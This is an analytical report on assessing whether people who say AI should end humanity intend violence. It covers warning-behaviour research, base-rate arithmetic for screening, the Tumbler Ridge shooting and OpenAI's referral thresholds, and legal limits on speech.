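In 1992 the US Secret Service, which protects the president, began a five-year study of assassins and would-be assassins. *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 2000) describes the results. The researchers examined all 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent person in the United States between 1949 and 1996. The targets included presidents, judges, business executives and celebrities.

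None of the 43 who attacked had directly threatened the target beforehand. Fewer than a tenth of all 83 had sent a direct threat to the target or to the police. Yet about two-thirds had said or written something suggesting they were considering an attack, usually to relatives, friends or colleagues, or in a diary. Fein (1995) had already distinguished making a threat from posing one. Some people who make threats also pose one, but many do not, and some people pose a threat without ever making one.

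These figures don't show that threats are harmless. The Secret Service investigates people who threaten the president, so it may have stopped some of them from attacking, and those people would be missing from the 83. Fein and Vossekuil acknowledge this and want investigators to look into every threat. The number of attackers is also small. If 5 percent of all such attackers threatened their targets first, the chance of finding none among 43 would still be 0.95^43, or about 11 percent.

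The result may also apply only to public figures. The Australians convicted of threatening to kill were often violent later, but most had threatened someone they knew. A man who threatens his former wife may want to frighten her, and he can probably reach her easily. Someone who plans to shoot a governor gains nothing by warning the governor's bodyguards. A supporter of extinction could attack either a public figure or someone they know, so a direct threat deserves attention and the lack of one is not reassuring.

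Fein and Vossekuil also looked for a typical assassin and did not find one. The 83 were between 16 and 73 years old, almost half had attended college or graduate school, and few had ever been arrested for a violent crime. Few had purely political motives. Many wanted fame, revenge, attention for some problem or to be killed by the police, though several believed that killing the target would save the world. Their feelings about the target could be almost irrelevant. One would-be attacker claimed to have supported the target politically and said that only being in jail over the attempt on his life had prevented a vote for him. Arthur Bremer, who shot Governor George Wallace of Alabama in 1972, seems to have chosen him only after failing to get near President Nixon.

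### The pathway to violence

According to Fein and Vossekuil, the idea of a planned attack usually develops over weeks, months or years, and the person then has to make a series of practical decisions. Threat assessors often describe this process as a pathway, usually with six steps. Frederick Calhoun and Stephen Weston set out the model in 2003, and Kupper and Meloy summarise it in *TRAP-18 Indicators Validated Through the Forensic Linguistic Analysis of Targeted Violence Manifestos* as a movement from grievance and violent ideas to action.

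| Step | What happens | What other people may notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Grievance | The person feels wronged, or feels that others have been. | Complaints that keep returning to the same injury |
| 2. Idea of violence | The person starts to see violence as an acceptable answer. | Admiration for earlier attackers, or talk of what somebody deserves |
| 3. Research and planning | The person chooses a target and works out how to attack it. | Unusual interest in someone's movements or a building's security |
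| 4. Preparation | The person gets the means and may rehearse. | A new weapon, unexplained purchases, a farewell message |
| 5. Approach | The person goes to the target or tests its security. | Visits with no obvious reason |
| 6. Attack | The person carries out the plan. | |

Intent, the fifth rung of the ladder in the first section, forms somewhere between the second and third steps of this path. Most people with a grievance never reach the second step, and many successionists do not seem to be on the path at all, because they are hopeful about the future and do not claim that anyone has wronged them. People can also turn back, as did some recruits to the 1972 plot in Chicago, who went to the authorities.

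Because researchers worked out the pathway by tracing attacks backwards, it can't show how many other people took the first few steps and stopped.

The steps do not always come in order, and an attacker may adopt an ideology late in the process. In July 2016 a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice, France, and killed 86 people. Bastiaens, van Prooijen and Jelicic (2025) report in *Seeing through Troubled Water* that he had been planning the attack for up to a year. He returned to practising Islam only three months before it, and showed signs of religious radicalisation only in the last two weeks. Noticing the planning might have given an assessor months to identify him, rather than the two weeks available to someone watching for extreme beliefs.

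### Leakage and other warning behaviours

People on the pathway to violence often reveal their plans to a third party, which is called leakage. A direct threat, by contrast, goes to the target or the police. A student who tells a friend "don't come to school on Monday" has leaked a plan without threatening anyone. Leakage may be a boast, a slip or a cry for help, and the listener may be the only person who can stop the attack.

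Leakage is one of 18 indicators in the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, which the forensic psychologist Reid Meloy developed to assess possible lone attackers. Eight of them, including leakage, are "proximal warning behaviours", which tend to appear close to the attack. The other ten are "distal characteristics", which usually develop over a longer period. These include a personal grievance, an ideology, reliance on an online community, a failed career, mental disorder and past criminal violence.

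In *The Feasibility and Utility of the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18)*, Allely and Wicks (2022) explain that trained assessors mark each of the protocol's indicators as present, absent or unknown, but do not add up a score. If they find several distal characteristics but no warning behaviours, they monitor the person and review the case regularly. A single warning behaviour is enough for active management, which may mean interviewing the person, talking to the family and checking records.

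Many harmless supporters of extinction would have at least two of the distal characteristics, since they have an ideology and discuss it online. An assessor who gave these characteristics much weight would end up monitoring many harmless people, including philosophers. The warning behaviours should fit far fewer supporters, though some are less clear than others. Fixation, for example, means an intense preoccupation with a person or cause, which could describe anyone who has written about extinction every week for ten years.

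Fixation is more worrying when it turns into identification, where someone sees themselves as a warrior or as the successor to earlier attackers. In Justice Trends' *Dr. Reid Meloy*, Meloy describes a study of 125 lone-actor terrorists in which fixation typically came before identification. A supporter of extinction making this change might go from saying "AI should replace us" to saying "I am the one who will clear the way for it".

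### Which signs separated attackers from other people?

A sign is useful only if it is more common among people who attack than among people who cause concern but do not attack. In *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners*, Almond, Zamany and colleagues (2026) tested the eight warning behaviours on 257 people in the United States and Canada, recruited through Mechanical Turk, who said they had threatened violence between 2015 and 2020. Of these, 133 said they had gone on to commit or attempt a violent act. The researchers excluded people who had made the threat during an attack or immediately before one. The table shows the percentage of each group that reported each behaviour.

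| Warning behaviour | Meaning | Violent (133) | Not violent (124) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Researching, planning or preparing an attack | 68% | 19% |
| Fixation | Intense preoccupation with a person or cause | 67% | 31% |
| Energy burst | More frequent or more varied activity related to the target | 65% | 17% |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, as if to test oneself | 62% | 15% |
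| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior, or as like earlier attackers | 62% | 16% |
| Leakage | Telling a third party of the intention | 61% | 14% |
| Last resort | Desperation that seems to leave violence as the only option | 61% | 19% |
| Direct threat | Threatening the target | 83% | 73% |

Direct threats were the most common behaviour in both groups and barely separated them. But everyone in the study had made some kind of threat, so it can't show how much making a threat raises the risk of violence. The other seven behaviours separated the groups well. When Almond and colleagues compared them with one another, pathway behaviour, energy burst and novel aggression were the best predictors, each multiplying the odds of violence by roughly three to four. Violent participants reported an average of 5.3 of the eight behaviours and the others reported about two, so a couple of warning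 behaviours do not mean that someone will attack.

These figures should be treated with caution because participants were describing their own past, and those who had been violent may have remembered more planning than there was. "Violence" included pushing and spitting, but 24 of the 133 said they had killed or tried to kill someone, a surprisingly high number for people doing short tasks on a website. Anyone who ticked "yes" to everything would have appeared both violent and to have shown every warning sign. Almond and colleagues did remove 88 people who gave different answers to the same question at the start and end of the survey, which should have caught many of the careless ones.

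Studies of terrorists and school shooters gave broadly similar results. Almond and colleagues describe one in which Meloy and others compared lone terrorists with people who had worried the authorities but did not attack. Pathway behaviour, identification, energy burst and last resort were more common among the attackers, and direct threats were less common. However, the samples were small, and the groups also differed in age and period. Another study compared German jihadist attackers with jihadists convicted of spreading propaganda, raising money or travelling abroad to join a terrorist organisation. According to Allely and Wicks, pathway behaviour distinguished the attackers most clearly.

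Leakage was much more common among the violent people in Almond's survey and in two studies of terrorists. Some other comparisons found no difference, probably because of how people come to the attention of the authorities. If a student becomes a "student of concern" by telling a classmate about a plan, then nearly every student of concern will have leaked, including those who never meant to carry out the plan.

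One study avoided this problem by using a comparison group in which everyone had also leaked. Bastiaens and colleagues report that German researchers examined prosecutors' files on 48 people who had planned or carried out an Islamist attack and 52 innocent suspects. They counted "leaking signals", which include revealing actions as well as words. The first group averaged 12.0 signals each and the innocent suspects 3.0. The first group's signals appeared on average a year before the planned attack. A single alarming remark was therefore weak evidence of intent, but many remarks and actions together were fairly strong evidence.

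Beliefs and grievances were much weaker signs of intent. Of the same German Islamist attackers, 65 percent had shown an interest in Islamist or Salafist ideology, so about a third apparently had not. Bastiaens and colleagues also cite interviews with 129 former radicals and extremists from twelve countries, 30 of whom had been violent. Support for violence was nearly as common among those who had never used it (76 percent) as among those who had (87 percent). Grievances were slightly more common among the nonviolent (81 percent) than the violent (73 percent).

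The German study of jihadists gives some idea of how accurate assessors can be when they rely on behaviour. Using the whole TRAP-18, the researchers correctly identified 65 percent of the attackers and 95 percent of the others. When they dropped the distal characteristics and gave some warning behaviours more weight, the figures were 80 percent and 93 percent. In a large population where hardly anybody is an attacker, the same error rates would mean that most of the people flagged were not attackers.

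All these studies looked back at past cases, and police and reporters search an attacker's life more thoroughly than anyone else's, which may exaggerate the differences. Some of the signs may also be coincidences. One comparison of 24 violent and 16 non-violent extremists found that the violent ones had more often sought terrorist training, which is a plausible sign of intent, but also that they were keener on team sports. When a study compares 40 people on many traits, a few differences will turn up by chance.

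Another reason for caution is that Meloy earns money from the TRAP-18 and has co-written much of the research on it. In one such study, Kupper and Meloy applied it to manifestos by 30 lone attackers, four of whom they classed as misanthropes. They found that leakage, identification, fixation and last resort were the most common warning behaviours, but they did not compare the manifestos with any by people who stayed peaceful.

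### Reading what people post

Often the only evidence is a stranger's post. In *Online Signals of Extremist Mobilization*, Brown, Smith and colleagues (2024) compared the posts of 26 right-wing extremists who later took action and were convicted of terrorism-related offences with those of 48 people who held similar views but had no such conviction. They analysed 119,473 posts by reading samples, sorting them by topic and training a computer to tell the groups apart. Posts about violent action, planning and logistics were related to taking action, while posts about ideology or hatred were not.

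This suggests that, when a supporter of extinction says something, whether it concerns practical details matters more than how monstrous it sounds. "Does anyone know when that building is empty?" contains no hatred, but in the wrong context it is much more alarming than "Humanity is a disease and deserves to be wiped out," which is horrible but ideological.

The finding seems to conflict with the Stormfront research, where non-violent users posted more "mobilisation" content than violent ones on ordinary days. But the two may measure different things. Mobilisation there included urging others to take part, which a committed activist might do for years, whereas planning and logistics are closer to doing something oneself. GNET also suggests that the violent users' posts may partly have reflected whatever the forum was discussing. And some of Brown's 26 may have been convicted partly because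 they had written about their plans, which would exaggerate the difference.

Extremists who say little online can be dangerous too. Bastiaens and colleagues cite a study of 109 violent and 268 non-violent terrorist offenders, in which those who produced extremist material or talked to other extremists online were less likely to have planned an attack than those who only read. The violent offenders were the most likely to have used the internet to learn about targets and methods. But in a study of 183 people convicted of offences related to al-Qaeda, nearly all of those whose only role was violent had openly expressed their ideology, compared with about a fifth of those who raised money or gave other support. Fundraisers have good reason to keep quiet, so whether attackers appear more or less outspoken than other offenders may depend on whom researchers compare them with.

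AI companies and social media platforms might hope that language models can tell intent from talk, but nobody seems to have published a test of whether a model can distinguish people who went on to attack from people with the same opinions who did not. The nearest work from 2025 is *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs*, which gave models a psychological questionnaire about violent behaviour to examine how they respond to conflict. The answers varied with the model and the kind of person it was playing, and some contradicted what criminologists would expect. The paper also criticises earlier work for assuming too readily that models understand offline events and subtle talk about conflict.

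Models have improved a lot since then and may now be better than most moderators at interpreting such talk. But the text often lacks the facts needed to judge intent. Even a very good model can't determine from the words "I have almost everything now" whether the writer has a weapon or is packing for a holiday. A model could help by finding the few posts that need a closer look, and somebody would then have to check the facts.

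### Eight questions to ask about a statement

The research suggests eight questions to ask when someone says that AI should end humanity. Is there a particular target? Is there a time? Does the person see a role for themselves, or expect machines to do the killing? Have they prepared anything? Are they looking for a weapon, a skill or access that they lack? Do they sound as if violence is the only option left? Have they recently lost someone or something important? What holds them back from violence?

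The first five are about planning. They matter most because they distinguish an attack from a wish and because an assessor can check the answers. Fein and Vossekuil advise investigators to look for facts that support or contradict what a person says about themselves. For example, a wife may know whether her husband went to the mayor's office last week. Asking her whether he "is the type" is rarely useful.

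The questions about desperation and loss are harder to interpret because crises are common among harmless people too. More than half of the 83 people in the Secret Service study had been through a major crisis in the year before, such as a bereavement, a lost job or a public humiliation. A recent crisis makes the answers to the other questions more urgent.

There is less research on what holds people back, since none of the eight warning behaviours measures restraint, but the question is still worth asking. Friends who would object, a job or a child to live for, or a sincere belief that killing is wrong could stop a person who has thought about violence. The people around someone also matter, and Fein and Vossekuil ask whether they oppose violence, ignore it or encourage it.

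### Three invented statements

Suppose a philosopher writes in a published essay, "If artificial minds could live better lives than ours, the disappearance of humanity would be no tragedy, and we should not stand in their way."

At three in the morning, a man writes on social media: "She's gone and I haven't slept. Let the AIs have it all. We were a mistake and I can't keep doing this."

A third person messages an online acquaintance: "People don't deserve this planet and the machines will do better with it. I've been round the conference centre on Mill Street three times. I have almost everything now. After Friday nobody will say I'm all talk."

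| Question | The essay | The late-night post | The message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target? | None | None, unless he means himself | A named building, and presumably the people in it |
| Time? | Some distant future | None, though he sounds near his limit | Friday |
| Role for the speaker? | Only to argue | None: the AIs act | Apparently the main one |
| Preparation? | None | None mentioned | Three visits and some purchases |
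| Capability sought? | None | Unknown | Nearly complete, if it means a weapon |
| Last-resort tone? | No | Yes, about his own life | Some, in the wish to prove that it isn't talk |
| Recent loss? | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| What holds them back? | Perhaps a belief that killing is wrong | Unknown, but he is still telling people | Nothing mentioned |

All three express the view that humanity should make way for AI. The philosopher defends it most carefully, but the essay is the least worrying of the three because it discusses a future that other agents would bring about, and nothing in it suggests a plan. The man who can't sleep may be in serious danger, mainly from himself, so the first thing to find out is whether he is thinking of suicide. The message would be alarming even without its first sentence, because it contains pathway behaviour, leakage and a possible date.

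These judgements are based on a few lines of text, and new facts could overturn any of them. If the philosopher began writing every day to a woman who campaigns against AI, then appeared outside her house, the philosopher would have singled out a target and approached her, and earlier lines that looked like theory would need a second reading. If the philosopher instead wrote a much more extreme book and went on teaching as usual, there would be little reason to change the judgement.

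If the man's sister says that he has had a bad week, is staying with her and has called a doctor, the immediate danger is probably lower. If she says that he blames his former manager for everything and bought a gun on Tuesday, he may be a danger to the manager and himself. His post mentions neither the manager nor the gun, so reading it more closely would not have revealed that danger.

Even the message could be innocent. The writer may be a technician with an odd sense of humour who is setting up a show and is tired of colleagues saying it will never be ready. Or someone else may have sent it. Fein and Vossekuil warn that a prisoner may sign another prisoner's name to a threatening letter to get him into trouble. But an assessor should not choose the harmless explanation just because it is possible. The conference centre can say whether it has hired a technician, and the assessor needs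 the answer before Friday. If the writer has been carrying a weapon near the building, Fein and Vossekuil would have investigators presume an interest in attacking and then try to rule it out.

The ideology contributes little to the danger. If the message began "AI is going to kill us all and somebody has to stop it", or "The council ruined my business", the visits, the purchases and the date would remain, and so would most of the danger. If the philosopher held either of these opinions, that alone would not be a sign of planning an attack.

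The ideology can still help an assessor understand a person who has begun to plan. Fein and Vossekuil found that attackers chose targets that suited their motives. If the conference on Mill Street is for people who want to halt AI development, the assessor may learn from the first sentence of the message why the writer chose that target and which other groups need a warning.

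## How often will such judgements be wrong, and when should words lead to action?

If attackers are rare enough, even a very accurate test for dangerousness will flag mostly harmless people. Friends, police and AI companies therefore often have to decide what to do about someone who is probably harmless but might not be. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user whose conversations had worried its reviewers, but it did not tell the police. In February 2026, she killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge.

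### Searching a million people for ten attackers

Suppose a million people say that AI should end humanity, and ten of them would at some point attack someone. Suppose also that a test identifies 90 percent of the future attackers and clears 99 percent of everyone else. These numbers are invented, and the test is probably better than any that exists.

| | Would attack | Would not attack | Total |
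|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 10,000 | 10,009 |
| Cleared | 1 | 989,990 | 989,991 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

The test finds nine of the ten attackers, but it also wrongly flags about 10,000 harmless people. Only about 1 in 1,100 of the people it flags would attack anyone. The test still provides some information, since a flagged person is about 90 times as likely to attack as the average member of the group.

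If *b* is the share of the group who would attack, *s* is the share of attackers the test catches, and *c* is the share of harmless people it clears, then

P(would attack | flagged) = *s* × *b* ÷ (*s* × *b* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *b*))

When *b* is very small, the share of flagged people who are real attackers depends almost entirely on *c*. For that share to be half, the test could wrongly flag only nine harmless people, or about one in 111,000. No existing way of judging people is nearly that accurate.

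Screening people for their opinions alone would be even less useful. It would flag all one million people in this example, because they all hold the opinion, and it would miss any attacker who had kept quiet.

The false positives also take up time that investigators could spend on real attackers. Spending three hours checking each of the 10,009 people would occupy about 17 full-time staff for a year. AI companies have far more than a million users to watch. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that goes through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones.

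### Learning more about fewer people

Investigators can do much better if they treat a flag as a reason to find out more. Suppose they give the 10,009 flagged people a second check that is as accurate as the first, then give a third to anyone still flagged.

| Checks so far | Attackers left | Harmless people left | Share who would attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 999,990 | 1 in 100,000 |
| One | 9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,112 |
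| Two | 8.1 | 100 | about 1 in 13 |
| Three | 7.3 | 1 | about 7 in 8 |

Three checks narrow the search to a short list, but they also miss more than a quarter of the attackers. The calculation assumes that the checks make independent mistakes, which is optimistic. A reviewer who takes a dark joke literally will probably do so again on a second reading, so the second check needs new facts, such as whether the person has bought a weapon or visited a possible target. In practice the checks' mistakes will overlap somewhat, so the results will be worse than those in the table.

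Checking in stages also limits intrusion. The first check might involve only reading public posts, and investigators would phone relatives or look at records only for people whom that check did not rule out.

Most real inquiries start with far fewer than a million people, such as when someone's sister mentions a gun or a classmate repeats a remark about plans for Monday. People reported this way are much more likely to be dangerous than the average supporter of extinction, so the same check is much more useful.

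### How good are the tools?

In the German comparison of jihadist attackers with other convicted jihadists, the best version of the TRAP-18, the protocol for assessing possible lone attackers, identified 80 percent of the attackers and cleared 93 percent of the others. The table applies those rates to groups of 100,000 people in which different shares would attack, to illustrate how much the results depend on that share.

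| Share who would attack | Attackers flagged | Harmless people flagged | Chance that a flagged person would attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.8 | 7,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80 | 6,993 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 800 | 6,930 | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 8,000 | 6,300 | 56% |
| 1 in 4 | 20,000 | 5,250 | 79% |

The tool would be useless for screening everyone who supports human extinction, but it might be quite useful to a team whose cases already include one dangerous person in every ten.

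Even the last rows may overstate how well the tool works. If the researchers chose how to weight the warning behaviours by looking at the same cases, the tool would probably do worse on new ones. The comparison group was also made up of convicted jihadists, so nobody knows how often the tool would clear a philosopher, a depressed teenager or an engineer who admires AI. It might clear them more often than it cleared the jihadists, since few of them have done anything that resembles preparation.

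A better study would assess people first and then wait to see who attacks, but an assessor who thinks someone is about to kill people cannot just wait. If the assessor intervenes and no attack follows, the intervention may have worked, or the person may never have been dangerous. Because these cases look the same, even a team with decades of experience may not know how often it is wrong.

A structured tool can still help people who know its limits. It prompts them to ask about a target or a weapon when they might otherwise react only to a horrible opinion, and to record what they have not yet found out. That is a reason to use it to guide an inquiry, but not to detain someone based on its result alone.

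### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, in northern British Columbia, killed her mother and brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). Her case is relevant here because an AI company had seen worrying words from her and had to decide whether to tell anyone, although she is not known to have wanted AI to end humanity.

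O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described that decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, 16 days after the attack. After an automated system flagged the account, human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account in June 2025 but did not refer it to the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for referral.

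The attack was eight months away, so the reviewers may have been right that it was not imminent. The threshold itself may be the problem, because attackers often plan for months, and a rule that requires imminent planning will exclude many people when there is most time to help them.

OpenAI had already changed its rule by the time of the letter. O'Leary wrote that mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts had helped to refine the criteria, and that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account. O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months ago", so the change probably began before the shooting. If so, reviewing accounts banned under the old rule might have caught this one in time, but O'Leary did not say whether anyone had reviewed them.

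The ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT either. She had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. In the letter, OpenAI promised to improve its detection of banned users who return, give Canadian police a direct contact, refer people to local support services, and regularly review the thresholds for automated flags.

In April, Sam Altman apologised to the town and said he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

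To judge whether OpenAI should have called the police, we would need to know how many other accounts looked equally worrying in June 2025 but belonged to people who have hurt nobody. Visiting all of them would have been an easy decision if there were ten, but a much harder one if there were 10,000. OpenAI does not seem to have published the number. No one can know whether a police visit would have prevented the attack, but a referral would at least have let the police compare the chats with whatever else they knew about her.

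The courts may eventually decide whether OpenAI was negligent. Thirty new claims in September 2026 brought the total against the company and Altman to 37 (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). Eby blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). Later that month, British Columbia also sued the company for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

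The victims' lawyers filed in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. In motions quoted in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026), the company asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that they should be tried in British Columbia because the case involves the province's police, schools, mental health services and gun rules. That argument leaves open whether a company has a duty to report what its users write.

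### When AI companies tell the police

OpenAI had faced the opposite criticism the year before. In a 2025 blog post, the company disclosed that it might tell the police if human reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that the news had infuriated people who did not want OpenAI to scan their conversations.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published two months after the letter to Solomon, describes how the company reviews conversations. Software flags them, trained staff read them in context, and a few cases go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company notifies the police. In 2025 it had said only that it "may" do so. The reviewers in the Tumbler Ridge case had looked for imminent planning, whereas the new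 policy refers to risk, which someone can pose without describing a plan.

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is roughly one referral per million users, or fewer. Governments made 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of the year, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, so the company now seems to volunteer urgent information more often than governments ask for it.

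OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not say how many led to arrests, how many involved threats to particular people, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Without these figures, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether most of the people referred were dangerous. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027 but has not committed to publishing any of the figures.

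In two of the referrals that became public, much remained uncertain even though the user's words were specific. In the first, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had noted her hobbies and the places she went, and described waiting for her in a gym car park. He also claimed to have bought several guns, though his lawyer later said that he owned none. OpenAI told the FBI, and the man pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). The referral was clearly justified, whether or not he would have carried out the killing, because he had named a victim, a place and a deadline.

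The other man, a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. According to Rijo, the man spent 54 days in custody before the authorities released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. The complaint is reasonable whether or not he is guilty, because a sentence about killing could be part of a plan or a story, and the replies might show which it was.

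Anthropic has also reported users. According to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), a woman in Florida faces a felony charge after telling the company's chatbot, Claude, about violent ideas. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) counts two reports to the police within six weeks, including one about a user in San Francisco who had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa, a consultant, found no published threshold for either report. OpenAI does publish a threshold, though a vague one, so Claude's users would find it harder than OpenAI's to know in advance what might lead to a report.

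Canada may force companies to be more open about how they alert the police. Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June 2026, would create a Digital Safety Commission, which would issue guidelines on when online services should notify the national police, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. Services would also have to describe any procedures they have for alerting the police and publish how often they use them, the law firm McCarthy Tétrault explains. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reports that chatbot companies would need crisis protocols for violence as well as for suicide and self-harm. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted.

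### What the law allows people to say

American law protects most statements of support for extinction. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction and held that a state may punish advocacy of violence only if it is directed to producing "imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. An essay that welcomes the replacement of humanity some day meets neither condition. Even the Gaia Liberation Front's call for others to exterminate humanity would probably have been lawful, since nobody was likely to act on it straight away. A state could, however, punish someone for urging an angry crowd outside an AI laboratory to burn it down now.

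The First Amendment also does not protect true threats of violence. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer who never answered, and he opened new accounts when she blocked him. The Colorado courts asked only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must also show at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker "consciously disregarded a substantial risk" that others would take the words as a threat of violence.

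After *Counterman*, "I was only joking" is not a complete defence. A man who knows that his joke will probably terrify someone and sends it anyway can be guilty even if he never meant to carry out the threat. Someone who did not realise how the words would sound has a better defence. This rule is harder to apply to chatbot conversations, because a user may assume that nobody will read them. It is unclear how often prosecutors could prove that such a user consciously ignored the risk of frightening someone.

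Threat law and threat assessment also have different purposes. The law punishes people for frightening others, even if they don't intend to attack and pose no danger. Assessors look for people who do intend to attack, many of whom never threaten their target and may have said nothing illegal. Police may still talk to someone whose words were lawful, and a private company may close an account over speech that a court would protect.

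Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects almost any attempt to convey meaning, but not violence or threats of violence, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026). Parliament may limit even protected speech if the government can show that the limit is reasonable and justified in a free and democratic society. Canada can therefore ban some speech that *Brandenburg* would protect in the United States, such as wilfully promoting hatred against a racial or religious group. That law would probably not cover hatred of all humanity, because it protects particular groups within the public.

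### Weighing the two mistakes

One way to think about when police should visit someone is to compare the harm of a missed attack with the harm of a mistaken visit. Let *p* be the chance that a person would attack, *q* the chance that a visit would prevent it, and *H* the number of mistaken visits that would together do as much harm as one attack. A visit is then worthwhile if

*p* × *q* × *H* > 1 − *p*

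If a visit prevents an attack half the time, and an attack is as bad as 1,000 mistaken visits, police should visit anyone with more than about a 0.2 percent chance of attacking. In the example of a million supporters, that threshold would rule out visits after one check, when the chance is 0.09 percent, but justify them after two, when the chance is about 7 percent. Someone who thinks an attack is as bad as 10,000 mistaken visits would send police to all 10,009 people flagged by the first check.

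People who disagree about referrals may therefore agree about the odds and disagree about *H*. A high value of *H* seems natural when an attack would kill eight people, and it can be right to act on a small probability. But the formula treats each visit as a separate event, and 10,000 visits would affect far more than 10,000 people, because others would hear that the police visit people for talking about extinction, and many would stop talking about it.

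Some of those who went quiet would be philosophers. Sending police to question David Benatar about his books would make nobody safer, and it would deprive society of an argument it may want to hear, if only to answer it. Others would be people in despair. *When the Chat Window Watches Back* cites a 2025 survey by Cognitive FX in which more than one in three people used AI chatbots for mental health support, most often because they feared judgement. The survey didn't cover fear of the police, but people who already hide their feelings from other people may well hide them from a chatbot that could report them.

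Sending the police after any dark remark could also make attacks harder to prevent. Nearly half of the mass shooters in the study of leakage had told somebody they intended to do harm. If people learn to expect the police, some future attackers will keep their plans to themselves. Friends may also hesitate to report a remark, for fear of ruining someone's life over a bad joke. A narrow, public threshold for police action would give people less reason to keep quiet.

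A mistaken visit can also seriously harm the person visited. A suicidal person may panic when armed officers arrive, and an employer or landlord may hear about the visit. If the Brazilian farmer is innocent, he lost nearly two months of his life.

Companies now have more incentive to report users. In 2025 OpenAI had reasons not to, because its users value privacy and reviewing cases costs money. Now it faces 37 claims over one person it did not report, while people who receive mistaken visits will rarely be able to sue or even make the news. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions* argues that Canada's bill would add to the pressure, because unclear duties and fines of up to 3 percent of global revenue would lead companies to go further than the law requires. The article comes from opponents of the bill, but the worry is reasonable. Publishing the number of mistaken referrals would help to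 counter this pressure, as would protecting companies that follow a careful process and still miss someone.

### Between doing nothing and calling the police

The choice is easier when a mild response is available. A friend can ask a question in private, and a company can end a conversation. If the person turns out to be harmless, the mistake is only embarrassing or annoying, so these responses require much less evidence.

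| Response | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | An argument or an obvious joke, with no sign of planning or distress | Later warnings may reach someone who never heard about this one. |
| Ask the person in private | A remark that is ambiguous or out of character | Someone who means it may lie. |
| Offer crisis support | Signs of despair or suicidal thoughts | The person may refuse, or also be thinking of hurting others. |
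| End the chat or pause the account | Repeated talk of hurting someone | The person may simply use another service. |
| Tell a parent or trusted contact | Distress that someone close could check on | The contact may be the intended victim. |
| Ask a threat assessment team to look into it | Several warning behaviours, but no sign that an attack is near | It takes time, and many places have no such team. |
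| Call the police | A named victim, a date, a weapon or other preparations | Officers may frighten or detain a harmless person. |

OpenAI has begun to use some of these responses. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it closes their teenager's account over violence. Adults can choose a trusted contact for OpenAI to notify when the user may need support, but the messages do not reveal what the user wrote.

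Nobody seems to have published evidence that any of these measures prevents violence. Closing an account stops the company from helping with an attack but doesn't address why the person wanted to carry one out. It may also hide the person from the only people who had noticed them. The Tumbler Ridge shooter lost one account and used another, and as far as the letter shows, nobody contacted her or her family after the ban. A call from someone trained to help might have been a better first step than silence or a police raid, though OpenAI would have needed someone to make it.

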